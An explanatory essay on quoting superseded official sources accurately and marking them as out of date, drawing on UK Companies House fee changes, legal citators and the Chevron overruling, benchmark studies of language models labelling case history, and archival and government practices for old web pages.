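# Quoting superseded official sources accurately and telling readers they are out of date

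## What a quotation promises and how official texts go out of date

A superseded source is a text issued by an authority that a later act, text or event has replaced, cancelled or made wrong, in whole or in part. Statutes, court rulings, fee lists, clinical guidelines and journal papers can all be superseded, and many can still be read and quoted years afterwards. Quoting one properly means copying the words exactly and telling the reader that they no longer hold. Lawyers, archivists and journal editors have long done both, and AI systems that answer questions from official documents now have to do the same.

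*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes an ordinary case from work at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. Someone planning a small charity asks Google what it costs to set one up, and an AI overview, a short answer that Google's AI composes from web pages, gives the price as £40 by post or £13 online. Incorporating a company has cost £124 by post and £100 online since 1 February 2026, as the fee list of Companies House, the UK's registrar of companies, correctly showed. The overview had drawn on an unmaintained page on GOV.UK, the government's website, that happened to mention charities. One participant in the department's user research wondered what else government had out there "designed to trip you up". The department has since begun taking down such unmaintained pages.

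The fee has changed three times since 2012. The starting figures come from the regulations that set them, *The Registrar of Companies (Fees) (Companies, Overseas Companies and Limited Liability Partnerships)* (2012). The later figures come from a Companies House news item, *Changes to our fees in June* (2016), the comparison of old and new prices in *Changes to Companies House Fees*, and the current official list.

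| In force from | Web form | Filing software | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2012 | £15 | £13 | £40 |
| 30 June 2016 | £12 | £10 | £40 |
| 1 May 2024 | £50 | £50 | £71 |
| 1 February 2026 | £100 | £100 | £124 |

So £13 was once a price for registering a company, but only through filing software and only until the end of June 2016. *Significant hikes to Companies House fees in 2026* (2025), from the accountants' institute ICAEW, gave a later price of £50 as the outgoing digital fee. Until May 2024, £13 and £40 were also the digital and paper prices of the confirmation statement, a different filing that companies make regularly. The overview may have repeated registration fees almost ten years out of date or used the prices of the wrong form, but the figures alone are not enough to tell which.

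Even £100 is only part of an answer because, according to the government's guide *Set up a charity*, a charitable company registers with Companies House, while a charitable incorporated organisation registers only with the Charity Commission.

### How an old page gets into a new answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Training produces a set of numbers, called the model's weights, rather than a collection of dated documents, so a model can reproduce a sentence from an old fee list with no record of when the list applied.

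The training cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends. If the cutoff is in 2023, that text doesn't include the £71 fee or the £124 fee, so without outside information the model can only give an older one. A later cutoff helps less than one might expect, because the paper fee was £40 for more than eleven years and web pages repeating that figure accumulated over that time.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. A search step finds documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. This gives the model text newer than its cutoff, along with whatever else the search finds. In the charity case, the system used another page even though the correct one was online and well maintained. Di Tunno and Starr attribute this to narrower questions and to "agentic" search, in which the AI takes several steps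 towards one aim and looks for pages that match the specific topic. GOV.UK had 700,000 published pages in February 2024. Most of the outdated ones used to have almost no readers, so their errors did little harm.

### Three questions that one answer can confuse

An older copy of the government's guide, also titled *Set up a charity*, includes the sentence "It costs £40" in its instructions for registering a charitable company by post. Nothing links this copy to the overview, but it is a simple test case. Suppose someone asks an AI system today what postal registration costs, and it replies with that sentence in quotation marks and a link to the page. Anyone checking the reply has three questions to ask.

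1. What are the source's words?
2. What is the source's official status now?
3. What is true now?

The reply gets the first one exactly right, which language models sometimes fail to do. It doesn't address the second, so a reader will assume the guide is current. It gets the third wrong by £84.

A text can be out of date without being marked as superseded, and a superseded text can still be right on some points. *Changes to our fees in June* carries no notice that anything later has overtaken it, but every registration price in its "new fee" column is now wrong. A price list from May 2024 has been superseded, yet its £30 fee for changing a company's name on paper is still correct because the 2026 increase didn't change it. Each question therefore needs its own evidence. A faithful copy of the text shows whether the quotation is accurate. A status record shows whether the text is in force,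 since when, and what has replaced it. A current source shows whether what the text says is still true.

### What quotation marks commit a writer to

Philosophers distinguish using an expression from mentioning it. In "Jim went to Paris" the writer uses the name to talk about a man; in "'Jim' has three letters" the writer mentions the name to talk about the word itself. Quotation marks are the standard way to mention an expression, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) shows that philosophers agree on very little about how they work.

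Donald Davidson's "Quotation" (1979) is the most influential paper on the subject. On Davidson's account, quotation marks refer by pointing at the words between them. They amount to the phrase "the expression a token of which is here", where a token is one particular written or spoken occurrence. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" then becomes *Bachelor. The expression of which that is a token has eight letters.* The sentence displays the quoted word and is about that word.

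A writer who puts "It costs £40" in quotation marks and attributes it to the guide is making a claim about the guide's wording, and that claim is true whatever registration costs today. For the same reason, nobody may update the figure inside the marks. Changing £40 to £124 would give the current price but misquote the guide. Similarly, one cannot replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man" in the sentence about eight letters, even though the two mean the same.

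In practice, most quotations both use and mention the quoted words. In *The government told charities that postal registration "costs £40"*, the writer uses the quoted words to report what the government told people and mentions them to show how it was worded. Davidson's account handles such mixed quotation well, since it lets a writer point at words while also using them. But without the attribution, the sentence becomes *Postal registration "costs £40"*, which a reader will take as the writer's own statement about the price. An AI answer that includes quoted fragments in its own sentences can shift from reporting a claim to asserting it within a few words.

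One of the many objections to Davidson's theory matters for exact copying. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that any displayed token has countless features (typeface, size, spelling, line breaks), so pointing at it doesn't settle which of them the quotation is about. García-Carpintero (2004) and others defend versions of the theory, and rival theories do without the pointing. Whichever theory is right, we need a convention for what counts as "the same words". In a verbatim quotation, the writer usually keeps the source's words unchanged and marks every omission and insertion.

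In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that a journalist had allegedly altered or made up. The U.S. Supreme Court held that quotation marks generally tell the reader that the words are the speaker's own, which adds authority to the statement and credibility to the writer's work. But it did not treat every deliberate alteration as a knowing falsehood. The alteration had to change the meaning materially, partly because turning rambling speech into print always involves some editing. Someone copying a fee table can hardly use that excuse, since the table was already in print. The Court also noted that "an exact quotation out of context can distort meaning". The date on which a text applied is part of its context and is easily left out.

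An accurate quotation can mislead because people infer more from a remark than it states. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that speakers and hearers rely on a shared expectation of cooperation, which includes maxims such as "be relevant", "be as informative as is required" and "do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". Hearers use this expectation to work out what a speaker has left unstated, and Grice called such an inference a conversational implicature. For example, a driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell, so the driver infers that the passer-by thinks so.

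Grice does not discuss quoting official texts, but his garage example applies to them fairly easily. Someone about to pay a fee asks what it is, and the answer quotes a government guide. A lapsed price would be useless to that person, and nothing suggests that the answer is meant to be useless, so they conclude that the guide is still current. As Grice observed, what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. A paraphrase such as "the guide puts the price at £40" invites the same conclusion.

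Grice's inference depends on what the hearer presumes about the speaker, so a reader who takes a language model's answer as an attempt to help will draw it whatever is or isn't going on inside the program. This answers the objection that a model, unlike Grice's speakers, may have no beliefs or intentions. A stronger objection is that the passer-by implicates only that the garage is *or may be* open, so perhaps a bare quotation suggests only that the guide *may* be current. That weaker suggestion could even be accurate if the system has no information on the guide's status, but it doesn't justify leaving out the status record when the system has it.

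In Grice's account, a speaker can also cancel an implicature by adding a clause that makes clear the usual assumption doesn't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the pattern "I do not mean to imply that…". A status notice, the words or mark that tell a reader the quoted text no longer holds, cancels an implicature in the same way. "This was the fee until 30 April 2024" cancels the suggestion that £40 is the price today, without changing the quotation.

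### Ways in which a text stops holding

"Out of date" covers several different events, and a notice that names the wrong one can mislead in its turn.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | A new text takes over the whole job of the old one | The 2012 fee regulations took the place of a 2009 set |
| Amended in part | A later text changes some words and leaves the rest in force | An amendment put £124 into the paper registration line of the 2012 regulations |
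| Repealed | The lawmaker cancels a provision, with or without a successor (for regulations the word is "revoked") | Regulations 4 and 5 of the 2012 set ended on 1 February 2026 |
| Overruled | A court rejects an earlier ruling, either in a later case or, as a reversal, on appeal in the same one | In *Masson* the Supreme Court reversed a 1989 appeal judgment |
| Withdrawn | The issuing body stops standing behind a text, often leaving it online | A GOV.UK guidance page stays up under an out-of-date banner |
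| Retracted | A journal formally states that readers should no longer rely on a paper | *The Lancet* in 2010 retracted a 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism |
| Expired | The text reaches an end date that its authors built in | Most of the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 lapsed after two years |
| Overtaken by events | Nobody touches the text, and the facts move on | The 2016 news item gives £12 as the "new fee" for web registration |

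One document can have several of these statuses at once. In the revised text of the 2012 regulations, the definitions at the front date from 2012, one regulation was removed in 2024, two more were replaced by rows of dots in 2026, and the amounts in the fee table come from different amendments. Calling the whole document "in force" is correct but doesn't help someone with a copy from 2012. Status applies to each provision, and sometimes to a single number, so a system that records it only for whole documents will get cases like this wrong.

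Retraction is different because it usually means the text was never reliable. A paper that a journal retracts for bad data was unreliable from the day it appeared, even if nobody knew, whereas an outdated £40 fee was once correct. Texts overtaken by events are probably the hardest for software to detect, because no one issues anything that a status record could include.

### When the old words are the right answer

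A point-in-time question is about what a source said or which rule applied on a given date. An example is what it cost to register a company on paper in March 2015. The answer is £40, and a system that "corrects" it to £124 has made a mistake. Each row of the fee table above gives a validity interval, the period during which a text applied. Answering a point-in-time question means finding the interval that contains the date.

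Disputes about past conduct work the same way. If a client complains that an agent overcharged for a paper registration in 2023, the relevant fee is the one in force that year. Answering historical questions requires the full series of superseded figures, which shows that the paper fee more than tripled in under two years after staying the same for more than a decade.

A revoked text sometimes still determines a future payment. The 2012 regulations revoked the 2009 fees, but regulation 7 still applied the 2009 fees to any document that reached the registrar by 30 September 2012 and went onto the register later, even though the new fees were in force by then.

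People seldom say what date their question refers to, so the system has to infer it. "What does it cost" and "what did it cost when I registered" call for different texts. Di Tunno, replying to a reader's comment on the department's post, reported that AI bots draw on press releases that contain specific figures, particularly once the main guidance page has changed, even though press releases are dated and an AI should in principle read them as history.

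## How legal citators flag cases that can no longer be relied on

When a court overrules an earlier decision, the old opinion stays unchanged in the law reports, where anyone can still quote it, and nothing on the page shows that it was overruled. So for two centuries American lawyers have kept separate records of how later courts treated earlier cases. The modern form is the citator, a service that tracks this treatment and flags cases that lawyers can no longer rely on.

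Ogden (1993), in *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law*, traces the idea of flagging overruled cases to Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Gray, Maine. Greenleaf based an argument on an English decision that seemed to settle the issue, but the court told him the decision had no authority because a later case had overruled it. He began collecting such cases and in 1821 published about 600 of them, with blank pages bound in for additions. The third edition, in 1840, listed 3,000.

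Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice who sent Greenleaf cases for the list, pointed out that courts often weaken a case without overruling it. A later opinion might leave a case "shaken", or "impugned only as to a single point". In 1818 Story had suggested marking each case with a letter, D for doubted and O for overruled, but publishers didn't adopt that kind of code until late in the century.

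### From a later case to a coloured flag

Shepard's, from the publisher LexisNexis, and KeyCite, on Thomson Reuters' research platform Westlaw, dominate the American market. Bloomberg Law has a third service, BCite. All three work backwards from later cases to earlier ones.

In 1966, for example, a federal appeals court decided *Katz v. United States*, which the Supreme Court reversed in 1967. An editor reads the 1967 opinion, works out how it affects the 1966 one, and picks a phrase from a fixed list, in this case "reversed by". Each phrase has a colour, and the one for reversals is red, so anyone who later opens the 1966 opinion in the database sees a red flag and can click through to the 1967 decision.

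The phrases below come from LexisNexis' *Valuable tools help you reach a decision point quickly and easily* and the much longer list in its *Shepard's Editorial Phrases*.

| Shepard's phrase | What the later court did | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled by | Expressly overruled or disapproved all or part of the case | Red |
| Abrogated by | Departed from the case in effect, without explicitly overruling it | Red |
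| Abrogated as stated in | Reported that some other decision had already abrogated the case | Orange |
| Questioned by | Doubted that the case was still valid, because of later events | Orange |
| Criticized by | Disagreed with it, perhaps without the power to change it | Yellow |
| Distinguished by | Found that the facts, or the law that applied, were different | Yellow |
| Explained by | Interpreted or clarified it | Blue |
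| Followed by | Relied on it | Green |

"Distinguished" is the label most likely to alarm newcomers needlessly. A court that distinguishes a case declines to apply it to the different facts of a new case, and the earlier rule usually still applies elsewhere.

Shepard's also has phrases for when the later case has itself come into doubt. "Abrogated by" is red, but "abrogated by questionable precedent at" is a neutral blue. The same problem arises when keeping status records for statutes or guidance, since the replacement text can also lapse.

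KeyCite uses fewer colours. According to Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags*, a red flag means that a case is no longer good law on at least one of its points, and a yellow flag means that it has some negative history short of reversal or overruling. KeyCite also has an "Overruling Risk" icon for cases that have been weakened without any court saying so. Suppose Case B overrules Case A, and Case C had relied on A for the same point. KeyCite marks C even if B never mentions it, whereas an editor looking only at direct citations would find nothing wrong with C.

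LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) shows the effect of these choices by comparing flags on 1,000 cases from a search for "admissibility of evidence". KeyCite had no flag on 77.3% of them, while Shepard's gave some signal to 98.7%. The two services gave red flags at similar rates, 2.4% for KeyCite and 2.6% for Shepard's, but may have given them to different cases. This is a vendor's study of its own product, and it counts flags without checking whether they were correct.

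A missing flag can mean that nothing is wrong with a case or that nobody has checked it. Bad Law Bot, a program from the research company Fastcase, searched later opinions for citations that described a case as reversed or overturned. It was highly accurate when it found one. But Fastcase's co-founder Ed Walters told LawNext, a legal technology news site, that the vast majority of overturned cases never get such a citation, so the program could not detect them.

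### The notice inside the citation

A flag exists only in the database, so it does not carry over when a lawyer copies a passage into a brief. American citation rules deal with this by putting the warning in the citation. Rule 10.7 of the Bluebook, the standard American guide to legal citation, covers "subsequent history", meaning what happened to a case after the cited opinion.

Tarlton Law Library's *Bluebook Legal Citation* uses *Katz* as its model. The citation starts with "369 F.2d 130 (9th Cir. 1966)", the volume, page, court and year of the appeals court's opinion. Then come "rev'd", short for reversed, and "389 U.S. 347 (1967)", where the reader can find the decision that reversed it. The whole notice of reversal takes about twenty-five characters and appears right next to the source it qualifies.

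A citation guide from Jacksonville University tells students to include a case's subsequent history in every full citation, apart from a few listed exceptions. But Tarlton's guide allows a shortened citation when the case already appears in the same footnote or one of the five before it, so a second quotation a few notes later can appear without "rev'd" beside it. Someone reading the whole brief will probably remember the reversal, but software that extracts only the later passage will miss it.

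The Bluebook also has a table of phrases for different kinds of case history, so writers can specify what happened to a case. CM Law Library Blog's *Bluebook Rule 10.7.1 & The Citing Slavery Project* gives the example of *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Its citation includes the phrase "superseded by constitutional amendment" and a reference to the Fourteenth Amendment, since "overruled" would mean that a court had made the change.

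### What Loper Bright left of Chevron

In *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Act required some states to run a permit system for new or modified stationary sources of air pollution. The agency let those states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace a piece of equipment without meeting the permit conditions if the plant's total emissions did not rise.

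*Chevron* set out a two-step method for reviewing an agency's interpretation of a statute it administers. The court first asked whether Congress had spoken directly to the precise question, and if so, Congress's intent settled it. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court asked only "whether the agency's answer is based on a permissible construction of the statute", and had to accept a permissible reading even if it would have chosen a different one. By the Cato Institute's count, federal courts cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions.

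On 28 June 2024, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference with the sentence "Chevron is overruled." The Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 statute on how agencies act and how courts review them, requires judges to use their own judgment about what a statute means and bars them from deferring to an agency simply because the wording is ambiguous.

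Those three words leave part of the 1984 opinion standing. Earlier on the same page, the Supreme Court wrote that it did "not call into question prior cases that relied on the Chevron framework". Rulings that particular agency actions were lawful remain precedents, and the Court expressly included *Chevron*'s own ruling on the Clean Air Act. Overturning one of them takes a special justification, and reliance on *Chevron* alone isn't enough.

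| Part of the 1984 opinion | Position since 28 June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Step one: where Congress's intent is clear, courts and agencies must follow it | Compatible with *Loper Bright*, though no longer half of a two-step test |
| Step two: where the statute is ambiguous, accept any permissible agency reading | Overruled |
| A footnote calling the judiciary "the final authority on issues of statutory construction" | In line with *Loper Bright* |
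| The ruling that the EPA's plantwide definition was lawful | Still a precedent |

A single red flag on *Chevron* would be correct under KeyCite's definition, since at least one point is no longer good law. Shepard's "overruled by" would also be correct, because it covers "all or part" of a case. Neither is much help to someone about to quote a particular sentence. The same flag appears whether a lawyer is quoting step two as current law, which is a serious mistake, or citing the plantwide ruling as a precedent, which is not.

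Cases that relied on *Chevron* are harder still to flag. Marking all of them as undermined would cast doubt on thousands of outcomes that the Court deliberately left alone, but marking none would miss passages in which judges explain, in the present tense, that they must defer to an agency. Timing also matters. The Court vacated the two appeals court judgments under review because both courts had relied on *Chevron*, while earlier holdings that relied on it kept their force as precedents. KeyCite's word "risk" is about right here, as long as readers take it as a reason to open the case.

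A notice about *Chevron* can also claim too much. Barczewski (2024) explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* that the *Loper Bright* ruling governs how courts resolve questions of statutory interpretation and does not legally bind agencies or Congress. A notice saying "Agencies may no longer interpret ambiguous statutes" would therefore be false, even if the quotation it accompanied were accurate.

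A footnote in the *Loper Bright* opinion is a good example of careful citation. To show that some courts had been avoiding *Chevron*, the opinion cites *Guedes*, a 2022 appeals decision, and adds "abrogated by" and the name of a 2024 Supreme Court case. Readers can see from the citation that *Guedes* had lost its authority but was still evidence of what that court had done in 2022.

### Flags on a single point of law

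Lawyers had complained about the all-purpose red flag well before *Loper Bright*. Above the Law's *Move Over Red Flag! Westlaw Introducing New KeyCite Marker* reported in September 2022 that a case that had lost all of its holdings on appeal got the same flag as one that had lost half, so lawyers had to read the whole opinion to tell which they had. Westlaw responded by adding a red-striped flag for cases overruled in part. According to Legal Current, Thomson Reuters' news blog, the striped flag also links to the language in the case that discusses the overruled point.

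In the Above the Law piece, Joe Patrice concluded that *Roe v. Wade* would probably get the striped flag, because the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion left *Roe*'s minor procedural holdings intact. Patrice found it "weird" that *Roe* might not count as the model red-flag case. The objection is fair. Most people look up *Roe* for its abortion holding, and a flag that accurately shows how many holdings survive can understate the importance of the one that was lost.

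A citator can be more precise by marking the affected passage as well as the case. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk* describes orange brackets around the paragraphs most likely to contain a compromised point of law. Shepard's does something similar with headnotes, the short editorial summaries of individual points that appear above an opinion. LexisNexis (2018) announced signals on individual headnotes, each leading to a report on that issue alone.

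### How often the citators are wrong

All of this depends on an editor choosing the right label. Paul Hellyer's *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018) tested those labels on 357 pairs of cases, each made up of an earlier case and a later one that cites it. For each pair, at least one of the three citators had labelled the citation negative. Hellyer read the opinions to see what the later court had done.

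All three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs. In some of the other 85%, the negative label was a false alarm and a service that gave no warning was right, so the rate of disagreement is not an error rate. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the pairs in which the treatment was truly negative, and BCite more than two thirds. The real miss rates are probably higher, because a pair entered the sample only if at least one citator had flagged it, which excludes any negative treatment that all three overlooked.

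Kristina Niedringhaus, reviewing the study in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, wrote that the mistakes came less from finding citing cases than from interpreting them. The sample included four cases that the Supreme Court had later overruled. Each citator mislabelled at least one of them, and one citator gave three of them a label other than "overruled". Some of these wrong labels then caused the service to mislabel other cases.

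Hellyer's numbers are eight years old, and the services have changed since then. LexisNexis's 2026 comparison can't update them because it doesn't assess whether flags are correct. A status record is an editor's judgment, so anyone building on citator data should let users check it against the later case.

### Language models as citators

In 2024 two companies came to opposite conclusions about whether a language model could label how a later opinion affects an earlier one without help from human editors, LawNext reported. Paxton AI launched a citator with no human editors and announced 94% accuracy on 2,400 test examples. The legal research company vLex, which had merged with Fastcase, found that AI could label about 60% of relationships with enough confidence. It paid a team of editors to label the rest, and they spent two years reviewing more than 700,000 references.

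Paxton's test asked whether a case had been overturned or upheld. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built a harder test from Hellyer's annotations. They left out the pairs of cases on which reasonable experts might disagree and kept the 239 for which they could get the full text of the later case. Four models labeled each pair twice, once using five broad categories and once using about 16 narrower ones. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and Alibaba's open model Qwen3 30B.

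Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the broad labels, with 79.1%, and GPT-5-mini on the fine ones, with 67.7%. Both results look weaker given how common one label was at each level. "Limited or distinguished" was an acceptable broad label for 156 of the 239 pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65%. Always answering "distinguished by" on the fine labels would have scored 55%.

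Status notices matter most for cases that a later court has invalidated. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 21 of the 30 pairs in the "invalidated" category. On the fine labels, GPT-5-mini found two of the six cases marked "overruled" and neither of the two marked "reversed by". These groups are tiny, but misses like these lead to confident quotation of law that is no longer valid.

One of the model's errors could happen with any official text. In a later case citing *Kail v. Heckler*, the court corrected a claimant who had read *Kail* too broadly. The model misinterpreted this as the court narrowing *Kail* itself, despite an instruction to look only at how the court treated *Kail*.

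Demir and Canbaz also argue that plain accuracy is the wrong measure, because mistaking "criticized" for "questioned" does far less harm than mistaking "overruled" for "neutral". They put the five broad categories on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and averaged the distance between the model's answer and the right one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.39 points on average. The measure is sensible, but it treats a missed overruling and an invented one as equally bad, and someone about to quote the case would probably rather be warned of an invented overruling than miss a real one.

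Comparing these results with Hellyer's does not show that the models had caught up with the commercial citators, because the tasks were too different. The models received the later case and only had to label it, while a citator also has to find it. It is also unclear whether the models read selected paragraphs or the full opinion, because the paper's description of the prompts refers to the former and its section on limitations refers to the latter.

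*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) used 236 pairs of cases from an official list of decisions that the U.S. Supreme Court has explicitly overruled. In each of three tasks, the model received the full text of the overruling opinion, typically around 17,600 words. The first task was to name the overruled case or cases. The second was to say whether the new case overruled the old one, answering "true", "false" or "unknown". The third was to say whether the old case had overruled the new one, which is impossible.

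| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The last column is a poor measure of legal reading, because a model can get it right by comparing two dates or by answering "false" every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models were relying on shallow logic, which seems reasonable for that task. The scores near zero are harder to accept at face value. Qwen3 was among the top three models on a test of long-document understanding, so something in the set-up may have contributed to its 2%.

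The middle column is the most useful one for anyone designing a citator. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times and wrongly said "false" 55 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed far fewer overrulings, but it answered "unknown" 131 times and was wrong only five times. Those "unknown" answers are more useful than GPT-5's higher score if they send the case to a human editor, as at vLex, but they are useless if they just mean that no notice appears. Because the right answer was always "true", the test can't show how often either model would report an overruling that never happened.

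One mistake in naming cases was to list only one of the two earlier decisions that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled. Another was to say that a 1914 opinion had overruled a 1925 case. GPT-5 also did worse on older overrulings. It correctly identified 82% of those since 1954 but 35% of those before 1882, although the oldest group has only 17 pairs.

All the models in both studies date from 2025, so the percentages describe that year's systems, not the limits of current ones. The design problems are less likely to become outdated. A model still has to find the later text, match the criticism to the right target and flag uncertain results.

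### Applying the method to a fee list

Most of a citator's design would work for other kinds of official text. A citator-style record for the old £40 paper registration fee would label that one line of the fee table "amended" and link to the regulations that made the change, so that readers could check the label. The record also needs a way to show that nobody has checked a line for changes, because an empty field doesn't make that clear.

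The citator method is harder to apply to government information. A court that overrules a case normally names it, so an editor can find the case and flag it. Government departments often publish a new price without mentioning the old page, press release or guide that still gives the previous one. No later document then leads an editor back to the outdated text, so the body that published it has to mark it.

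## How archives and governments mark old pages without altering them

A department that marks an old page as out of date can easily spoil it as evidence. If someone corrects a figure, nobody can check later what the page told people. Archivists had this problem with paper long before the web, and their rule is to leave the record as they received it and add signed, dated notes around it.

The rule against altering old pages rests on a strict idea of evidence. ISO (2016), the international standards body, describes evidence in its records management standard as proof of a transaction that is "inviolate and complete". Similarly, NARA (2005), the US National Archives and Records Administration, told federal agencies that a web record has integrity if it is "complete and unaltered". It warned that an agency may face litigation if it can't verify what its site contained on a given date.

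Live pages still have to change, so NARA suggested several ways to track the changes, including dated copies of the whole site and short comments in a page's HTML, the code behind the visible page. One sample comment reads "Updated by MDG on 03/02/03". It records who made the change and when, as an archivist would want, but browsers don't display it, so it can't serve as a status notice. It also doesn't keep the earlier wording, and NARA pointed out that comments alone won't let anyone reconstruct what visitors saw.

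### Showing whose words are whose

American archivists follow the Society of American Archivists' *Describing Archives* (2020), a standard for writing catalogue entries and finding aids (guides to a collection's contents). It requires archivists to document what they do to records and to be clear about what they know, what they don't, and how they know it.

In the finding aid for the Frances Parsons Davis papers, folder headings in quotation marks come from the original folders, and the archivist wrote all the others. In the Dorothy Adlow papers, square brackets enclose dates and other details that the archivist added. An archivist who found a 1931 staff list in a folder labelled "Current staff" could therefore write *"Current staff" [list dated 1931]*, and readers could tell the original label from the correction. Archivists can also record the history of the finding aid itself, as in the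 standard's example "Finding aid written by Dan Smith, 1998", which continues with the name of a reviser and the date of the revision.

Archives also mark gaps where material has left a collection. When staff rearranged the papers of the forester Gifford Pinchot at the Library of Congress, they wrote "removed from collection" in the container list wherever the rearrangement left a gap.

The rule against altering old text is harder to follow when a title is offensive, because there is a good reason to change the words. *Our approach to offensive terminology* describes how the National Archives, the UK government's official archive, handles such language in its 24 million catalogue descriptions. When staff reuse an original file title, they put its offensive terms in quotation marks and may add a cautionary note. They replace offensive wording only if it is neither part of the record's title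 nor quoted from the record. Keeping the old terms preserves evidence of how officials wrote and helps researchers find the files.

Jersey Heritage's *Cataloguing Offensive Terminology and Imagery Policy* (2026) requires both quotation marks and a warning in square brackets at the end of the description. The warning begins with "This description contains terminology which is recognised as offensive" and explains that the wording comes from the original record. Because the warning is part of the description, anyone who copies the whole entry copies it too.

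In most cases the University of Toronto Libraries' *When a record title includes an offensive term supplied by the creator* also favours keeping the title, with an explanatory note and current terms in brackets so that people can find the record without typing a slur. According to the guide, the catalogue software gives a word in the title ten times the basic weight in a search and a word in the content description five times, so where staff add a word affects who finds the record. The Libraries' *When an archivist has described a record using an offensive term* instead tells staff to correct the wording, record the change with a name and date, and store the old finding aid.

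Archives differ on whether the original or the new wording should come first. Laurier Archives and Special Collections' *Guidelines for Reparative and Inclusive Description* puts the archivist's new title in square brackets in the main field and moves the original to an "alternate title" field. A program that reads only the main title will therefore miss the original.

This practice is a good model for the form of a status notice. It is a less useful guide to the notice's effect on readers, because few people act on a file's title, but many pay fees and fill in forms based on an old web page.

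### Notices on government pages

Search engines and AI systems often run a page through a program that keeps the main text and discards menus, styling and anything else that looks like decoration. This can remove a notice that is obvious on screen. The last column of the table is a judgment based on each notice's position, except for the White House sites, where an extraction result is available.

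| Notice | Typical wording | Position | Link to current text | After text extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada, "archived" | "This page has been archived on the Web" | Start of the content, just after the main heading | Optional | Very likely kept |
| GOV.UK, "withdrawn" | "This page has been withdrawn because it's out of date" | Banner on the page | Publisher can add one | Uncertain |
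| UK Government Web Archive | A statement that the site is an archived one | Red banner that the archive adds to its copy | None known; the redesign links to other captures | Probably lost |
| US White House sites, "frozen in time" | "This is historical material" | Top of the home page | None | Kept on two home pages |
| Internet Archive, context | "This is an archived web page that was included in a report" | Yellow banner that the archive adds to its copy | To a fact-check or other context | Probably lost |

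The Canadian notice has the best position because it appears in the content as an ordinary heading and paragraph, and a separate bar at the top of the screen links to it. The Government of Canada's *Archiving content*, which now has "ARCHIVED" in its own title, made the notice mandatory for pages kept online for reference, research or record keeping. Publishers can add what replaced the page and why. The sample text names a new web standard and explains that the government rescinded the old one. Canada also told publishers not to use the notice instead of deleting redundant, outdated or trivial pages.

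On GOV.UK, publishers can withdraw a page or unpublish it. According to *Retire outdated content*, part of the site's publishing guidance, a withdrawn page stays at the same address under a banner. It no longer appears in GOV.UK's own search but still appears in Google's. People can also open its attachments directly from Google without seeing the banner. *Withdraw or unpublish standard content types* addresses this by telling publishers to add "[Withdrawn]" to each attachment's title and put a statement or watermark on files such as PDFs. The word in the title is more likely than a watermark to survive text extraction, because a watermark may be only an image.

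A link to the replacement can also go out of date. For infrastructure plans that change often, such as the route of the HS2 railway, *GOV.UK content retention and withdrawal archiving policy* recommends linking to the collection of plans rather than to the latest plan, so that the link always leads to the current version.

The UK Government Web Archive, which The National Archives runs, marks archived pages with a red banner that is separate from the page itself. An undated blog post by The National Archives explains that the banner is meant to stop people confusing an archived site with a live one. The banner sometimes pushed a site's menu down over other content, so the archive's contractors designed a new one. A program that reads only the archived page's own code would miss such a banner, but one that reads the page as displayed on screen might detect it.

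American "frozen in time" notices are plainer. At the end of each presidency, NARA keeps a copy of the White House website and doesn't update it. When a program extracted the text of the Biden White House home page, the notice was the first line. It was also the first line on a Clinton-era site kept by NARA, followed by a now outdated warning that NARA "is disabling" an old internet protocol after 24 September 2021. The home pages don't show whether the notice survives on the thousands of pages beneath them.

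A short line in the body text can be enough to warn readers that a page may be out of date. *Removing content* (2013), a GOV.UK blog post about an old procedure, has a notice above its first paragraph saying that the information "may now be out of date" and pointing to the current guidance. Text extraction also kept this notice.

### What an "archived" label leaves open

Even a notice that survives may not show whether a page is out of date. "Archived" means that the page is a copy from a certain date, not that anything has replaced its text. The National Archives' *About the UK Government Web Archive* describes taking snapshots of a site throughout its life, so a page captured last week and still correct has the same banner as one from 2005.

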